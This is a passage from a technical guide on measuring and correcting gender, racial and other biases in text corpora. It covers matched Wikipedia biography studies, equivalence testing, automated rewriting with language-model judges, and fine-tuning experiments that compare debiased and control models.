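| Asian American | 738 | 711 | 792 | 854 |
| Hispanic/Latinx American | 973 | 711 | 1,017 | 1,027 |

Before matching, all three groups seemed to have longer articles. After matching, Asian Americans had significantly shorter ones, and the other two differences were no longer significant.

For gender, they matched 64,828 pairs of articles. The women's articles averaged 669 words, about 16% shorter than the men's 792. Earlier unmatched studies had found women's articles to be longer, though in Graells-Garrido and colleagues' data the difference was tiny (6,013 characters against 5,955) and its direction varied by occupation. Matching may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the later study also used newer data, covered only living people and left out unfinished articles. The Asian American result is better evidence of the effect of matching,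 because the matched and unmatched comparisons come from the same dataset.

Part of the gender gap in length may arise because the women's articles are newer and have had less time to grow. Field and colleagues reported article age but didn't match on it. On average, the women's articles were 111 months old and had 126 edits, while the men's were 129 months old and had 147. That is about 1.14 edits per month for both, so editors don't seem to be neglecting women's articles once they exist.

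Comparing languages can rule out more explanations because it holds the people fixed. In 912 matched pairs, both people had an article in Spanish as well as English. In Spanish, the articles about African Americans averaged 660 words, while their matches' articles averaged 824. In English, the same African Americans had slightly longer articles than their matches, but the difference was not significant. Differences between the people's lives can't explain why the gap appears only in Spanish. The gap may still reflect which people Spanish-speaking readers care about.

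Field and colleagues also found a difference in framing. "Personal life" sections made up 8.5% of articles about non-binary people and 2.7% of the articles matched with them. The gap for transgender women was similar. These sections often discussed gender identity, so the articles presented it as noteworthy mainly for these groups.

An earlier study, *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016), came closer to measuring tone. It counted how often positive and negative words were adjectives. An adjective turns an action into a trait, as when "hurt the victims" becomes "is violent". Positive words were adjectives about 9% more often in men's biographies, and negative words were adjectives about 2% more often in women's. Editors were therefore slightly more likely to present merits as character traits in men and faults as character traits in women. The effect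 is very small, but it remained after Wagner and colleagues controlled for profession and century of birth.

### What matching cannot fix

Matching on categories assumes that editors assign them the same way for everyone. Graells-Garrido and colleagues mention a controversy over editors who moved women out of "American Novelists" and into "American Women Novelists". A woman who was moved no longer shares that category with male novelists, so the algorithm might match her with a man from her home town who has a different job, or find no match at all. Field and colleagues saw no sign that uneven categories distorted their matches, but their method can't detect bias in the categories themselves.

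Matching also leaves out people who have no close counterpart. The data contained 108,915 women before matching, and about 40% of them are missing from the results. Editors may write differently about these women, particularly those who work in fields with few men.

Who gets an article in the first place can also skew the comparison. Wagner and colleagues found that women on Wikipedia appeared in 13% more language editions than men, after adjusting for profession and decade of birth. They suggest that women have to be more notable than men to get an article. If so, a woman may be more accomplished than the man she is matched with, and articles of equal length would understate her accomplishments. However, Field and colleagues later found that women appeared in fewer languages than their matches, averaging 5.4 versus 6.1, so it is unclear whether women still have to be more notable.

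The result also depends on the comparison group. African American women had articles in 1.3 fewer languages than comparable unmarked American women, but in about 0.5 more languages than comparable unmarked American men. An audit that used only one of these comparisons would be misleading.

Finally, researchers can match on too much. If editors were slower to start articles about women, matching articles by age would hide the effects of that delay.

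### Clustering and multiple comparisons

An auditor also has to work out how much of a matched gap could be due to chance. Mentions in the same document aren't independent, just like the 900 sentences about one minister. If each article is about one group and has *m* mentions whose scores have a correlation of *r*, the true standard error is √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) times the one calculated as if all mentions were independent. With 20 mentions per article and a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is 1.7 times as large. A gap of 0.05 with an apparent standard error of 0.02 looks significant, but the true standard error is 0.034, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

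The usual solution is to resample whole documents, or whole matched pairs, thousands of times and see how much the gap varies. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), which tests language models' judgements about social groups, resamples whole scenarios for the same reason. In Field and colleagues' data, one man's article could be matched with articles about up to ten women, so an auditor should resample pairs that share a man's article as a group.

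False positives are a problem here, as they are with long word lists. Graells-Garrido and colleagues compared 340 fields from the fact boxes in Wikipedia biographies of women and men and found 12 significant differences. At the usual 5% level, about 17 should be significant by chance, so the count by itself is no evidence of a difference.

One of the 12 differences is nevertheless certainly not due to chance. Editors had filled in the "spouse" field for 6.86% of women and 1.56% of men. The published test values match those obtained by treating these percentages as counts, as if there were only 100 biographies of each gender. There were actually 893,380 biographies in total, which makes the difference more than 70 standard errors. Differences in occupation may still explain part of this gap.

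A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which for 340 tests gives about 0.015%. Field and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences reported. Both methods help an auditor who is looking for bias, but they don't help a curator prove that a corpus is free of it, because a stricter threshold makes real differences easier to miss. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of bias in language models' decisions, none of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The study doesn't treat that result as sufficient evidence that the models are unbiased, and relies mainly on equivalence tests.

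### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test determines whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter. The auditor first sets a margin, for example 0.05, and treats any gap between −0.05 and +0.05 as small enough to ignore.

Suppose a curator corrects a corpus and then measures a gap of 0.02 between its treatment of women and men, with a standard error of 0.02. The gap is one standard error from zero (p = 0.32), so it isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the corpus now treats them alike.

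The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin:

- **Could the true gap be −0.05 or lower?** The observed gap is (0.02 + 0.05)/0.02 = 3.5 standard errors above −0.05. The p-value is 0.0002, so the data rule this out.
- **Could the true gap be +0.05 or higher?** The observed gap is (0.05 − 0.02)/0.02 = 1.5 standard errors below +0.05. The p-value is 0.067, so the data don't rule this out at the 5% level.

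The corpus fails because it has to pass both tests. Calculating the 90% interval is a quicker way to get the same answer. The interval is 0.02 ± 1.645 × 0.02, or −0.013 to 0.053, and its upper end is outside the margin. It is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error. If the observed gap stayed at 0.02, about 20% more data would be enough to pass.

Significance and equivalence can come out in any combination:

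| Gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.013 to 0.053 | No | No |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.006 to 0.026 | No | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.012 to 0.028 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.064 to 0.096 | Yes | No |

"No significant difference" shouldn't count as a pass, because collecting very little data would make it easy to pass. With a standard error of 0.05, even a gap of 0.09 isn't significant. In large corpora, by contrast, *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) notes that even very subtle differences can be significant.

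The result depends heavily on the margin. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested whether the way a version of GPT-4.1 treated different groups had changed over a year. Five of nine comparisons passed with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, and none passed with a margin of 0.10. An auditor who chose the margin after seeing the results could get either answer, so auditors have to fix the margin beforehand, ideally at the smallest gap that would matter to readers or users.

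Another option, which *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses, is to report the tightest margin the data support. For the curator's corpus, that margin is 0.053. Readers can then judge whether a gap of that size would be acceptable.

If a curator claims that sentiment, quotation and naming are all within their margins, each has to pass its own test. The curator doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because the claim fails if any one of them fails.

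### Which differences are unfair?

Suppose an audit finds that family life takes up 8% of women's biographies and 5% of matched men's, and that chance can't explain the difference. Whether the difference is unfair depends on values, so it can't be settled with a statistical test.

Researchers often leave those values unstated. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many didn't explain what was harmful, to whom or why. Their review excluded studies that measure bias in text itself, but the criticism applies to them too. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers from the previous decade and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias.

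One possible standard is equal portrayal, under which similar people should get similar descriptions. By this standard, 8% against 5% is unfair whatever the reason, and editors should write more about men's families or less about women's. The standard is easy to apply, since an auditor needs only the text and a good set of matches. It is also common. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that a model that ignores group differences could pass 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models.

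Wang, Phan and colleagues object that some differences are real and should be recognised. For example, the US military draft applies only to men. Similarly, if a woman had to give up her post when she married, her biography should mention the marriage, even if a marriage wouldn't matter in a male colleague's biography. This may be one reason Wagner and colleagues found a significant difference in family- and gender-related vocabulary only for people born before 1900. But their test compared only the 200 most typical words and phrases for each gender, so it can't show that the difference has disappeared for people born later.

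People who put accuracy first would accept the 8% if family really did shape these women's careers more. An auditor can partly test this by looking only at people recorded as married in an independent source. If the biographies mention the marriages of 60% of the married women but only 40% of the married men, different marriage rates can't explain the gap.

Editors might reply that their sources write more about women's families than about men's. Wagner and colleagues argue that editors are still responsible for differences in language, because Wikipedia expects them to use their own words. This argument is convincing for wording but less convincing for content, since an editor can't describe a man's family if no source mentions it.

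Accuracy also isn't always the right goal. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to invent American chief executives, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of real chief executives and 49.8% of the population, and it isn't obvious which figure the models should match. Zheng and colleagues argue that a statistic doesn't become a standard of fairness just because it is correct. They would use the real share of chief executives only for a purpose that calls for it, such as simulating the workforce. Their study is about who appears, not how they are portrayed, but the same argument applies to portrayal. There is good reason for an encyclopedia to reflect the facts of people's lives, but much less reason to preserve a habit of mentioning women's children in a corpus for training a recruitment tool.

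A third approach is to judge differences by the harm they do. The extra 3 points might be harmless if they come from a paragraph near the end of each article, but they might reflect a demeaning portrayal if the articles introduce scientists as somebody's wife. Blodgett and colleagues argue that demeaning portrayals are harmful in themselves, even if they don't lead to consequences such as losing a job. They also recommend starting from the experiences of the people affected, which here would mean asking women how they see such biographies.

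The evidence on harm is mixed. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed people image search results containing errors, such as a photo of a woman wrongly labelled as containing an oven. Errors that fitted a stereotype upset people more, especially women, but had almost no immediate effect on their beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. But men tended to be more bothered when the software wrongly detected items like cosmetics in photos of men than in photos of women. A curator who removed whatever upset people most would then be protecting a gender norm. The researchers conclude that harm can't be the only guide.

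An auditor who asks a language model to decide which differences are unfair needs to specify the standard, because the verdict can depend on whether the question is how groups do differ or how people should treat them. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* asked models both questions, and one model, Qwen3-32B, switched between an equal and an unequal verdict in 36% of scenarios.

The choice of standard also affects the matching. An auditor who matches women and men on number of children accepts that parents' biographies may say more about family. One who matches on occupation accepts, at least for that comparison, that women and men may appear in different jobs. Auditors should therefore list what they matched on and explain each choice.

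## Rewriting tone and framing directly

Once an auditor has compared texts about similar people and found an unfair difference, a curator can edit the wording so that comparable people get comparable descriptions. This goes further than filtering or swapping because it changes the information readers get about a person, and it can make the text false.

The profiles of the two pharmacists describe similar events like this:

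> Last year Keller cut waiting times by a third and opened a second dispensary.

> Last year colleagues helped Laura bring down waiting times, and the board gave her a second dispensary.

An editor could change the sentence about Brandt in at least three ways:

| Edited sentence | Tone | Agency | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Last year colleagues supported Brandt in bringing down waiting times, and the board provided a second dispensary." | Slightly more formal | Hardly changes, since colleagues and the board still do everything | Keeps the facts |
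| "Last year Brandt cut waiting times by a third and opened a second dispensary." | Same as Keller's | Same as Keller's | Invents the figure, drops the colleagues and the board |
| "Last year Brandt brought down waiting times with colleagues' help and received a second dispensary from the board." | Neutral | Higher, since she now brings down the waiting times | Keeps the facts |

The last edit is the best one, because the original already implies that Brandt brought waiting times down. The edit still gives her less agency than Keller, and an editor can't tell from the text whether that is fair. Perhaps Keller's colleagues helped him too and the reporter never asked. To find out, the editor would have to call the hospital. The invented version would score better on an automatic measure of tone or agency, because it makes the two descriptions identical.

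### Neutral words and stronger verbs

Early systems worked mostly on single words. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* describes a system trained on Wikipedia edits that estimates how likely each word is to be biased and uses the estimates to guide the rewriting. In 46% of test sentences, it made exactly the same change as the human editor. In one headline, it replaced "exposed as an unprincipled politician" with "described as an unprincipled politician", which doesn't imply that the accusation is true.

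However, the system can't detect when a loaded word is accurate. It changed a man's "exploitation" of leased labour to his "actions", and when a user selected the word "massacre" for editing, it wrote "incident". The paper suggests adding fact-checking to identify when the claim behind a word is true.

*PowerTransformer* (2020) edits verbs to give people more or less agency. It hides the verbs that Sap and colleagues' list marks for agency, gives a language model a target level of agency, and makes verbs at that level more likely. For example, "Darla wanted a soft drink" becomes "Darla ordered a soft drink". *PowerTransformer* argues that such a system has to change what happens, because a paraphrase would keep the bias. Changing events may be acceptable in fiction, but the system also changed "Allie was failing science class" to "Allie was taking science class", which would be a serious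 error in a school report.

*PowerTransformer* also tested its method on 767 film scripts, rewriting only the sentences about women. Before the edits, men had more high-agency verbs, with a coefficient of 1.2 in a regression relating agency to gender. Afterwards, the coefficient was −62.6. The paper presents this reversal as a success, but a coefficient that large usually means the regression can separate the groups almost perfectly, so high-agency verbs had probably become a new marker of women. The result also depends on a single list of verbs, which was used both to guide the edits and to score them.

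Language models can now rewrite whole passages from an instruction, but they tend to change too much. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to neutralise 200 biased Wikipedia edits. It removed 79% of the words that human editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words it did. On average it took out about six words and added eight, while the editors took out two or three and added one or two. Crowdworkers still judged its versions more neutral about 70% of the time. Newer models may follow an instruction to make minimal edits more closely.

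Some recent systems include rules about when to leave text unchanged. *Acmite* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias in language models, gives the rewriting model five examples. In one, the model keeps a description of a female engineer who leads by evidence. In another, it rewrites a nurse's maternal warmth as a professional response to an emergency. A separate prompt tells the model not to create a reverse stereotype. But two of the examples make the people gender-neutral. A curator who did that throughout a corpus would reduce the number of women in it.

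Changing how a story is framed can affect readers differently from changing its wording. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested rewritten headlines from the liberal American broadcaster MSNBC on conservatives. Replacing emotive words with milder ones did not change how much they trusted the headlines. Reframing the issue increased their trust without putting off liberal readers. The study was about political slant, so it doesn't show how readers respond to changes in the portrayal of women or minorities.

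### Matched messages and the Persuasion Bias Index

In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) tested whether rewriting makes texts for different groups more alike, and whether the result depends on who measures it. The texts were short messages about energy and climate that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote for particular audiences in an earlier study, *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026).

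Each of the 660 gender pairs has one message for men and one for women, both from the same model and with the same stance, theme, region and age group. Another 330 sets contain a message for each of four age groups, which gives six pairs per set and 1,980 age pairs in total.

The earlier study introduced the Persuasion Bias Index (PBI) to measure how forceful a message is:

PBI = (*H* − *L*)/(*H* + *L*) + (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*) + 0.1 × *I*

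*H* and *L* count high- and low-agency verbs, *C* counts words that express certainty, such as "will" and "must", *D* counts hedges, such as "might" and "could", and *I* counts imperatives. A message with three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, two certainty words, no hedges and two imperatives scores 0.5 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.7. A message with two verbs of each kind, one certainty word, one hedge and one imperative scores 0 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, which is 1.6 lower.

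In short messages, a single word can change the PBI a lot. If "will" is the only word of its kind in a message, replacing it with "might" lowers the PBI by 2, while the average gap within a gender pair was only 0.73.

Islam used a different model for each step. Qwen2.5, a small model from 2024, rewrote messages to make them more similar to the messages they were paired with. DeepSeek-V3.1, the selection judge, rated how much the two messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force (pressure on the reader to act) and warmth, each from 0 to 3. The pipeline accepted an edit only if DeepSeek's average rating fell, the PBI gap grew by no more than 0.1, and the new message stayed close to the old one in wording and length. Gemma 4, the independent evaluator, then rated the final pairs without information about the edits or the intended audience.

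Islam compared several editing policies, all of which keep the original pair if the pipeline rejects the edit. The numbers below are changes in Gemma's average of the four ratings, and negative numbers mean the messages became more alike.

| Policy | Gender pairs edited | Change, gender | Age pairs edited | Change, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always edit the message with the lower PBI | 20.9% | −0.009 | 22.5% | −0.018 |
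| Try each message, keep the better edit | 36.7% | −0.022 | 39.3% | −0.026 |
| Edit both messages | 17.9% | −0.027 | 15.8% | −0.030 |

All of these except −0.009 are statistically significant, but they are tiny. The original averages were 0.71 for gender and 0.82 for age, so even the best policy removed less than 4% of the difference. Gemma also gave each pair an overall rating. Of the 242 gender pairs that the "better edit" policy changed, this rating improved for 26, worsened for 5 and stayed the same for 211. More than half of that policy's advantage over always editing the lower-PBI message came from editing more pairs rather than from choosing the right message to edit.

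Islam then tried three methods that aim only at the PBI. One replaces words by fixed rules, one applies every rewrite by Qwen, and one applies only the rewrites that pass checks on the PBI and wording. Olmo 3.1, a model from another family, rated the results as well as Gemma. These are the figures for gender:

| Method | PBI gap, before and after | Change in Gemma's rating | Change in Olmo's rating |
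|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 0.73 → 0.31 | +0.053 | +0.063 |
| All Qwen rewrites | 0.73 → 0.57 | +0.090 | +0.103 |
| Filtered Qwen rewrites | 0.73 → 0.50 | +0.033 | +0.046 |

Every method shrank the PBI gap but made the messages less alike according to both evaluators. The same happened with the age pairs. A curator who looked only at the index would have reported that word replacement removed more than half of the bias.

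Islam doesn't isolate the cause. One likely reason is that counts of single words are a poor guide to the overall impression of a message. Another is that the PBI leaves out warmth, so closing a PBI gap doesn't correct differences in warmth. Messages for women contained more warm words than messages for men, and warmth increased steadily with the age of the audience.

It is also unclear whether readers would notice any of these changes. One annotator rated 160 of the pairs, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the models' (0.21 to 0.35). The experiment used generated messages about energy, which differ from newspaper articles or biographies. It therefore shows that a score and an evaluator can differ on the direction of a change, but not how often they would in a natural corpus.

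### When the same score selects and grades

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that writes news articles, detects biased sentences and rewrites them. The paper reports that rewriting reduces bias by 82% to 92%, measured as the fall in the bias probability given by the system's own detector, which also picks the sentences to rewrite. The rewrites therefore score as less biased on that detector, but a reader might still find them biased.

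Using the same score to choose edits and to measure the result guarantees some apparent improvement. Suppose a rewriter makes edits that have no real effect, and a judge's scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the pipeline keeps only edits that score lower than the original, it keeps half of them by chance, and those score 0.23 lower on average. With the rejected half counted as no change, the corpus appears to improve by 0.11, about four times the largest effect in Islam's policy table.

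A deterministic judge doesn't solve this, because the errors include consistent quirks, such as a reaction to exclamation marks. A different judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which together were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, and nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

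In the example above, a second judge's ratings would show a false improvement of 0.024 with a correlation of 0.21, and 0.044 with a correlation of 0.39. These correlations come from other tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the problem, but the false improvements are about as large as the improvements Islam measured. The increases in disparity from the PBI methods are more convincing in this respect, because no judge's ratings were used to select those edits.

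Agreement between judges is some evidence that they are right. When *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) replaced GPT-4o with a Qwen model as the judge, the pattern of gender differences stayed much the same, with correlations above 0.8. But judges can also agree because they share a mistake, and only outside evidence can rule this out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends calibrating each judge against known correct answers for each model it assesses.

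For a curator, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Before editing, choose the measures and the largest gap that is acceptable. Include at least one measure that will play no part in writing or selecting the edits.
2. Let one model propose edits and another choose among them. Reject any edit that adds, drops or changes a fact.
3. Fix the final texts before the evaluation starts.
4. Have an evaluator from a third model family score the original and final texts in the same run. Hide which is which, and randomise the order.
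5. Average over all texts, including those that stayed the same.
6. Have several people rate a sample without knowing which texts changed, and have others check the edits against the originals for factual errors.

The comparison in step 4 has to use one evaluator throughout because absolute scores vary so much between evaluators. Olmo rated the same pairs up to 0.78 higher than Gemma did on individual dimensions. Step 5 also matters because, in a separate run of the policy that always edits the lower-PBI message, counting only the edited gender pairs would have raised the measured improvement from 0.010 to 0.044.

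Human ratings are necessary because models can misjudge the effect of their own edits. Feroz and Kunst had six models simulate the conservative readers in their study. All six predicted that replacing emotive words would help, but the change had no effect on the real readers.

### What an edit can damage

The most obvious danger is that a rewrite changes the facts. One of Islam's accepted rewrites changed a message's audience from young women to senior women, to match the message it was paired with, and replaced advice on energy habits with support for energy policies. Such an edit makes the two messages more alike, and a program that checks only for overlapping words can miss it. Automatic checks flagged a possible change of meaning in 23% to 24% of all pairs under the policy that keeps the better edit, and in 14% to 16% when both messages changed. Most of these flags came from a single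 test that may be too strict, so the percentages are not error rates. An earlier attempt to remove sentiment from product reviews had the same difficulty, because the facts in a review often reveal the opinion.

Rewriting also flattens style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that language models used fewer first-person pronouns and longer words when they rewrote personal stories. The effect was strongest in oral-history transcripts, and asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced it by only about a third. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models also replace far more of a writer's words than people do when they revise their own essays.

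If a curator uses a language model to rewrite only the texts about women, a classifier could use the model's style to identify which texts are about women. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that models tend to write more positively than people, so the rewriting could also raise these texts' average sentiment score without describing anyone more fairly. Rewriting both groups' texts avoids that imbalance but makes twice as much writing more uniform.

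Rewriting archival text, such as the parliamentary speeches on women's suffrage, destroys historical evidence. Quotations need particular protection, because a changed quotation attributes words to someone who never said them.

Medical notes are a harder case, since they can affect a patient's care. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* describes a planned system to automatically replace stigmatising terms in nurses' notes. But a term like "aggressive" may be an unfair judgement or a clumsy warning that the patient hit someone, and the next nurse needs to know which. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* suggests alerting the clinician to the word instead. That seems safer, because the clinician knows what happened and can choose a more precise description.

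Finally, a curator has to decide which side to edit. In the running example, text about women averages −0.05 and text about men +0.10. The curator could close the gap by raising the women's average, lowering the men's or moving both to +0.025. The text about men needs correcting if reporters flatter men, and the text about women does if reporters leave out women's achievements. The gap score doesn't show which is happening, and a smaller gap can come with side effects. In one of Islam's examples, a pair became more alike while its average PBI rose by 1.05, so the messages to the two audiences were, on average, more forceful than before.

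### Labelling or reweighting the original

A curator can often avoid these problems by leaving the wording alone and giving some texts more weight in training. Suppose half of the 1,000 mentions of women average −0.25 and the other half +0.15. To raise the overall average from −0.05 to +0.10, the warmer half must count seven times as much as the colder half. Every sentence stays authentic, but the 1,000 mentions then provide only about as much statistical information as 640 equally weighted ones.

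Weighting can also distort the subject matter. If most of the colder mentions are about politicians, giving those mentions less weight also reduces coverage of women in politics, so the weighting should be done within each occupation. Curators should also balance only a few measures at a time, since Serrano and colleagues found that balancing thousands of single words made word pairs less balanced. Weighting also can't add what the text lacks, such as direct quotations from female pharmacists in a newspaper that never quotes them.

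Labels preserve even more. A curator can label a profile that paraphrases its subject, uses her first name or describes her by how much her colleagues like her, and note how the label was assigned and how reliable it is. A historian can then study the pattern, and a developer can exclude or reweight the texts, but labels don't help users who ignore them.

Rewriting makes the most sense for new or generated text, where there is no historical record to protect, and for drafts whose authors can check the changes. A curator who rewrites an existing corpus should keep the original next to each edited passage and record the reason for the change and the model that made it. Users can then undo mistaken edits, and train one model on each version to test whether the edits change the model's behaviour.

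## Testing whether models trained on corrected data behave differently

A curator who keeps both the original and the corrected version of a corpus can train a model on each and compare the results. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most tests fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a relatively small amount of text. Such a test needs at least three models:

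1. the existing model, with no further training
2. the same model fine-tuned on the uncorrected text
3. the same model fine-tuned on the corrected text

Measuring the effect of correction requires a second model fine-tuned on the uncorrected text, because fine-tuning itself can change the sentiment gap. Suppose the existing model writes about women and men with a sentiment gap of 0.20, and fine-tuning lowers the gap to 0.12 with corrected text and 0.13 with uncorrected text. The correction then accounts for only 0.01 of the change. Without the second model, the correction would seem to have removed 40% of the gap.

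Fine-tuning on uncorrected text can lower a bias score for at least two reasons. The new text may be less biased than the model's earlier training text. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at language, and weaker models tend to score as less biased. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) found a correlation of 0.75 between ability and measured bias across 16 standard models, and 0.83 across nine models trained on very little text.

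The uncorrected text should match the corrected text in source, length and number of training steps. If the correction deletes 5,000 sentences, the control should lose 5,000 random ones. If a language model rewrote the corrected text, it would also help to test a version that the same model paraphrased without trying to remove bias, since the model's style may itself have an effect. Each version needs several training runs. If three runs on the same text give gaps of 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16, a difference of 0.01 between two versions is too small to interpret.

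Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used such a control in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They gave their baseline model as many extra training steps as their debiased ones and found that the extra steps made no significant difference to fairness. This may be because the steps used the same kind of text the model had already trained on.

### A full pipeline, tested on three models

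Görge and colleagues criticise earlier studies for comparing debiased models only with the existing model, and include the second model in their own test. They corrected a 50-million-token sample of web text, news and Wikipedia in four steps:

1. They compiled the word lists described earlier.
2. They counted the words for each group. For two groups, their imbalance score is the distance of either group's share from 50%. The sample had 592,243 words for men and 235,461 for women, so men had 71.6% and the score was 0.216.
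3. One language model flagged possible stereotypes, and a larger one looked for linguistic signs of a strong stereotype, such as generalisation. The pipeline deleted the strongest, which came to 13,452 of the 509,658 sentences that mention gender.
4. They swapped words for the larger group with words for smaller ones.

They compared two ways of swapping. The basic one changes eligible sentences with a probability of one half. The careful one limits the number and kind of sentences it changes. It usually uses a language model to choose the new word, and a language model also checks the result. One person then judged 100 of each method's decisions, and counted a decision to leave a sentence unchanged as correct if the sentence needed no change.

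| | Sentences changed | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, basic | 38% | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender, careful | 16% | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age, basic | 34% | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age, careful | 2% | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion, basic | 30% | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion, careful | 6% | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

The percentages of sentences changed are out of the sentences that mention the groups, not the whole corpus. For age and religion, careful swapping kept more of the text correct but hardly changed the balance. Görge and colleagues explain that writers use "he" and "she" routinely but mention age or religion mainly when it is relevant to the subject, so a swap makes sense in few sentences.

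For gender, basic swapping changed more than twice as many sentences as careful swapping but left a larger imbalance. The score doesn't show which group is ahead, but basic swapping must have overshot, because turning at least one male word into a female one in 190,000 sentences brings the words for women to more than half of the total. An imbalance of 0.121 therefore means that about 62% of the words now referred to women.

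Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the versions corrected for gender, Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). For the uncorrected control, they used a similar amount of text made up only of sentences that mention gender. These are the results for the largest model on four standard bias tests. The ideal score is 0.5 on CrowS-Pairs and 0 on RedditBias and BBQ, and lower is better on HONEST.

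| Llama 3.1 8B | No fine-tuning | Uncorrected text | Basic swapping | Careful swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| BBQ | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |

The model fine-tuned on carefully swapped text showed less bias than the existing model (first column) on all four tests, by two thirds on RedditBias. But the model fine-tuned on uncorrected text did better than both on three of the four, so the first comparison alone doesn't show that swapping reduced bias. Across all three models, careful swapping beat the existing model in nine of 12 comparisons, but beat the model fine-tuned on uncorrected text in only four of 12.

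The loss of ability also came from fine-tuning itself. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of general ability, fell from 60.0% to 53.6% after fine-tuning on uncorrected text and to 54.6% after fine-tuning on text corrected by careful swapping.

### More women in every occupation

Görge and colleagues also wrote a simpler test, in which a model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." 100 times each. Ten of the occupations are stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male. They report imbalance scores, which convert into women's share of the gendered words in the completions:

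| Llama 3.1 8B | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71% | 21% | 50 points |
| Uncorrected text | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Basic swapping | 85% | 64% | 21 points |
| Careful swapping | 74% | 47% | 27 points |

Here the corrected text clearly changed the model. With careful swapping, completions for male jobs were almost evenly split between men and women, while those for female jobs became even more female. Görge and colleagues call this over-correction and attribute it to swapping in only one direction, since the text gained female engineers but no male nurses.

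The last column gives a somewhat better picture of the correction. The model wrote about women more often whatever the job, but gender depended less on the job than after training on uncorrected text. The other two models showed the same pattern. So the correction weakened the link between gender and occupation, but a curator who wanted equal numbers of men and women in every job would need to swap in both directions.

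### Correcting Wikipedia for one group at a time

A correction aimed at one group may also affect others. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026) edited English Wikipedia by deleting sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotyping a group, deleting every sentence that mentions the group, or swapping references to two groups, such as women and men. They trained two small, old models, TinyBERT and GPT-2, on the edited text, both from scratch and starting from already trained versions.

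The main test was StereoSet, in which a model chooses between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped version of a sentence. A score of 50 means no preference, and a higher score means the model prefers stereotypes. Each row of the table below shows how deleting text about a group affected the results for that same group in a TinyBERT model trained from scratch.

| Group | Baseline | Stereotyped sentences deleted | All mentions deleted |
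|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.5 | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| Men | 51.8 | 49.6 | 45.9 |
| Black people | 53.2 | 51.4 | 50.2 |
| White people | 53.4 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| Christians | 60.2 | 57.7 | 48.1 |
| Muslims | 64.3 | 61.1 | 57.1 |

All twelve scores fell, which is unlikely to be chance. But a lower score isn't always better. Deleting every mention of men took the score for men from 1.8 above neutral to 4.1 below it.

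Scores for other groups also changed. Deleting stereotyped sentences about men raised the score for Black people from 53.2 to 56.5. Further training TinyBERT on text that never mentioned white people raised its score for Christians from 56.5 to 63.7. Zheng and colleagues conclude that correcting data for one group can unpredictably harm others.

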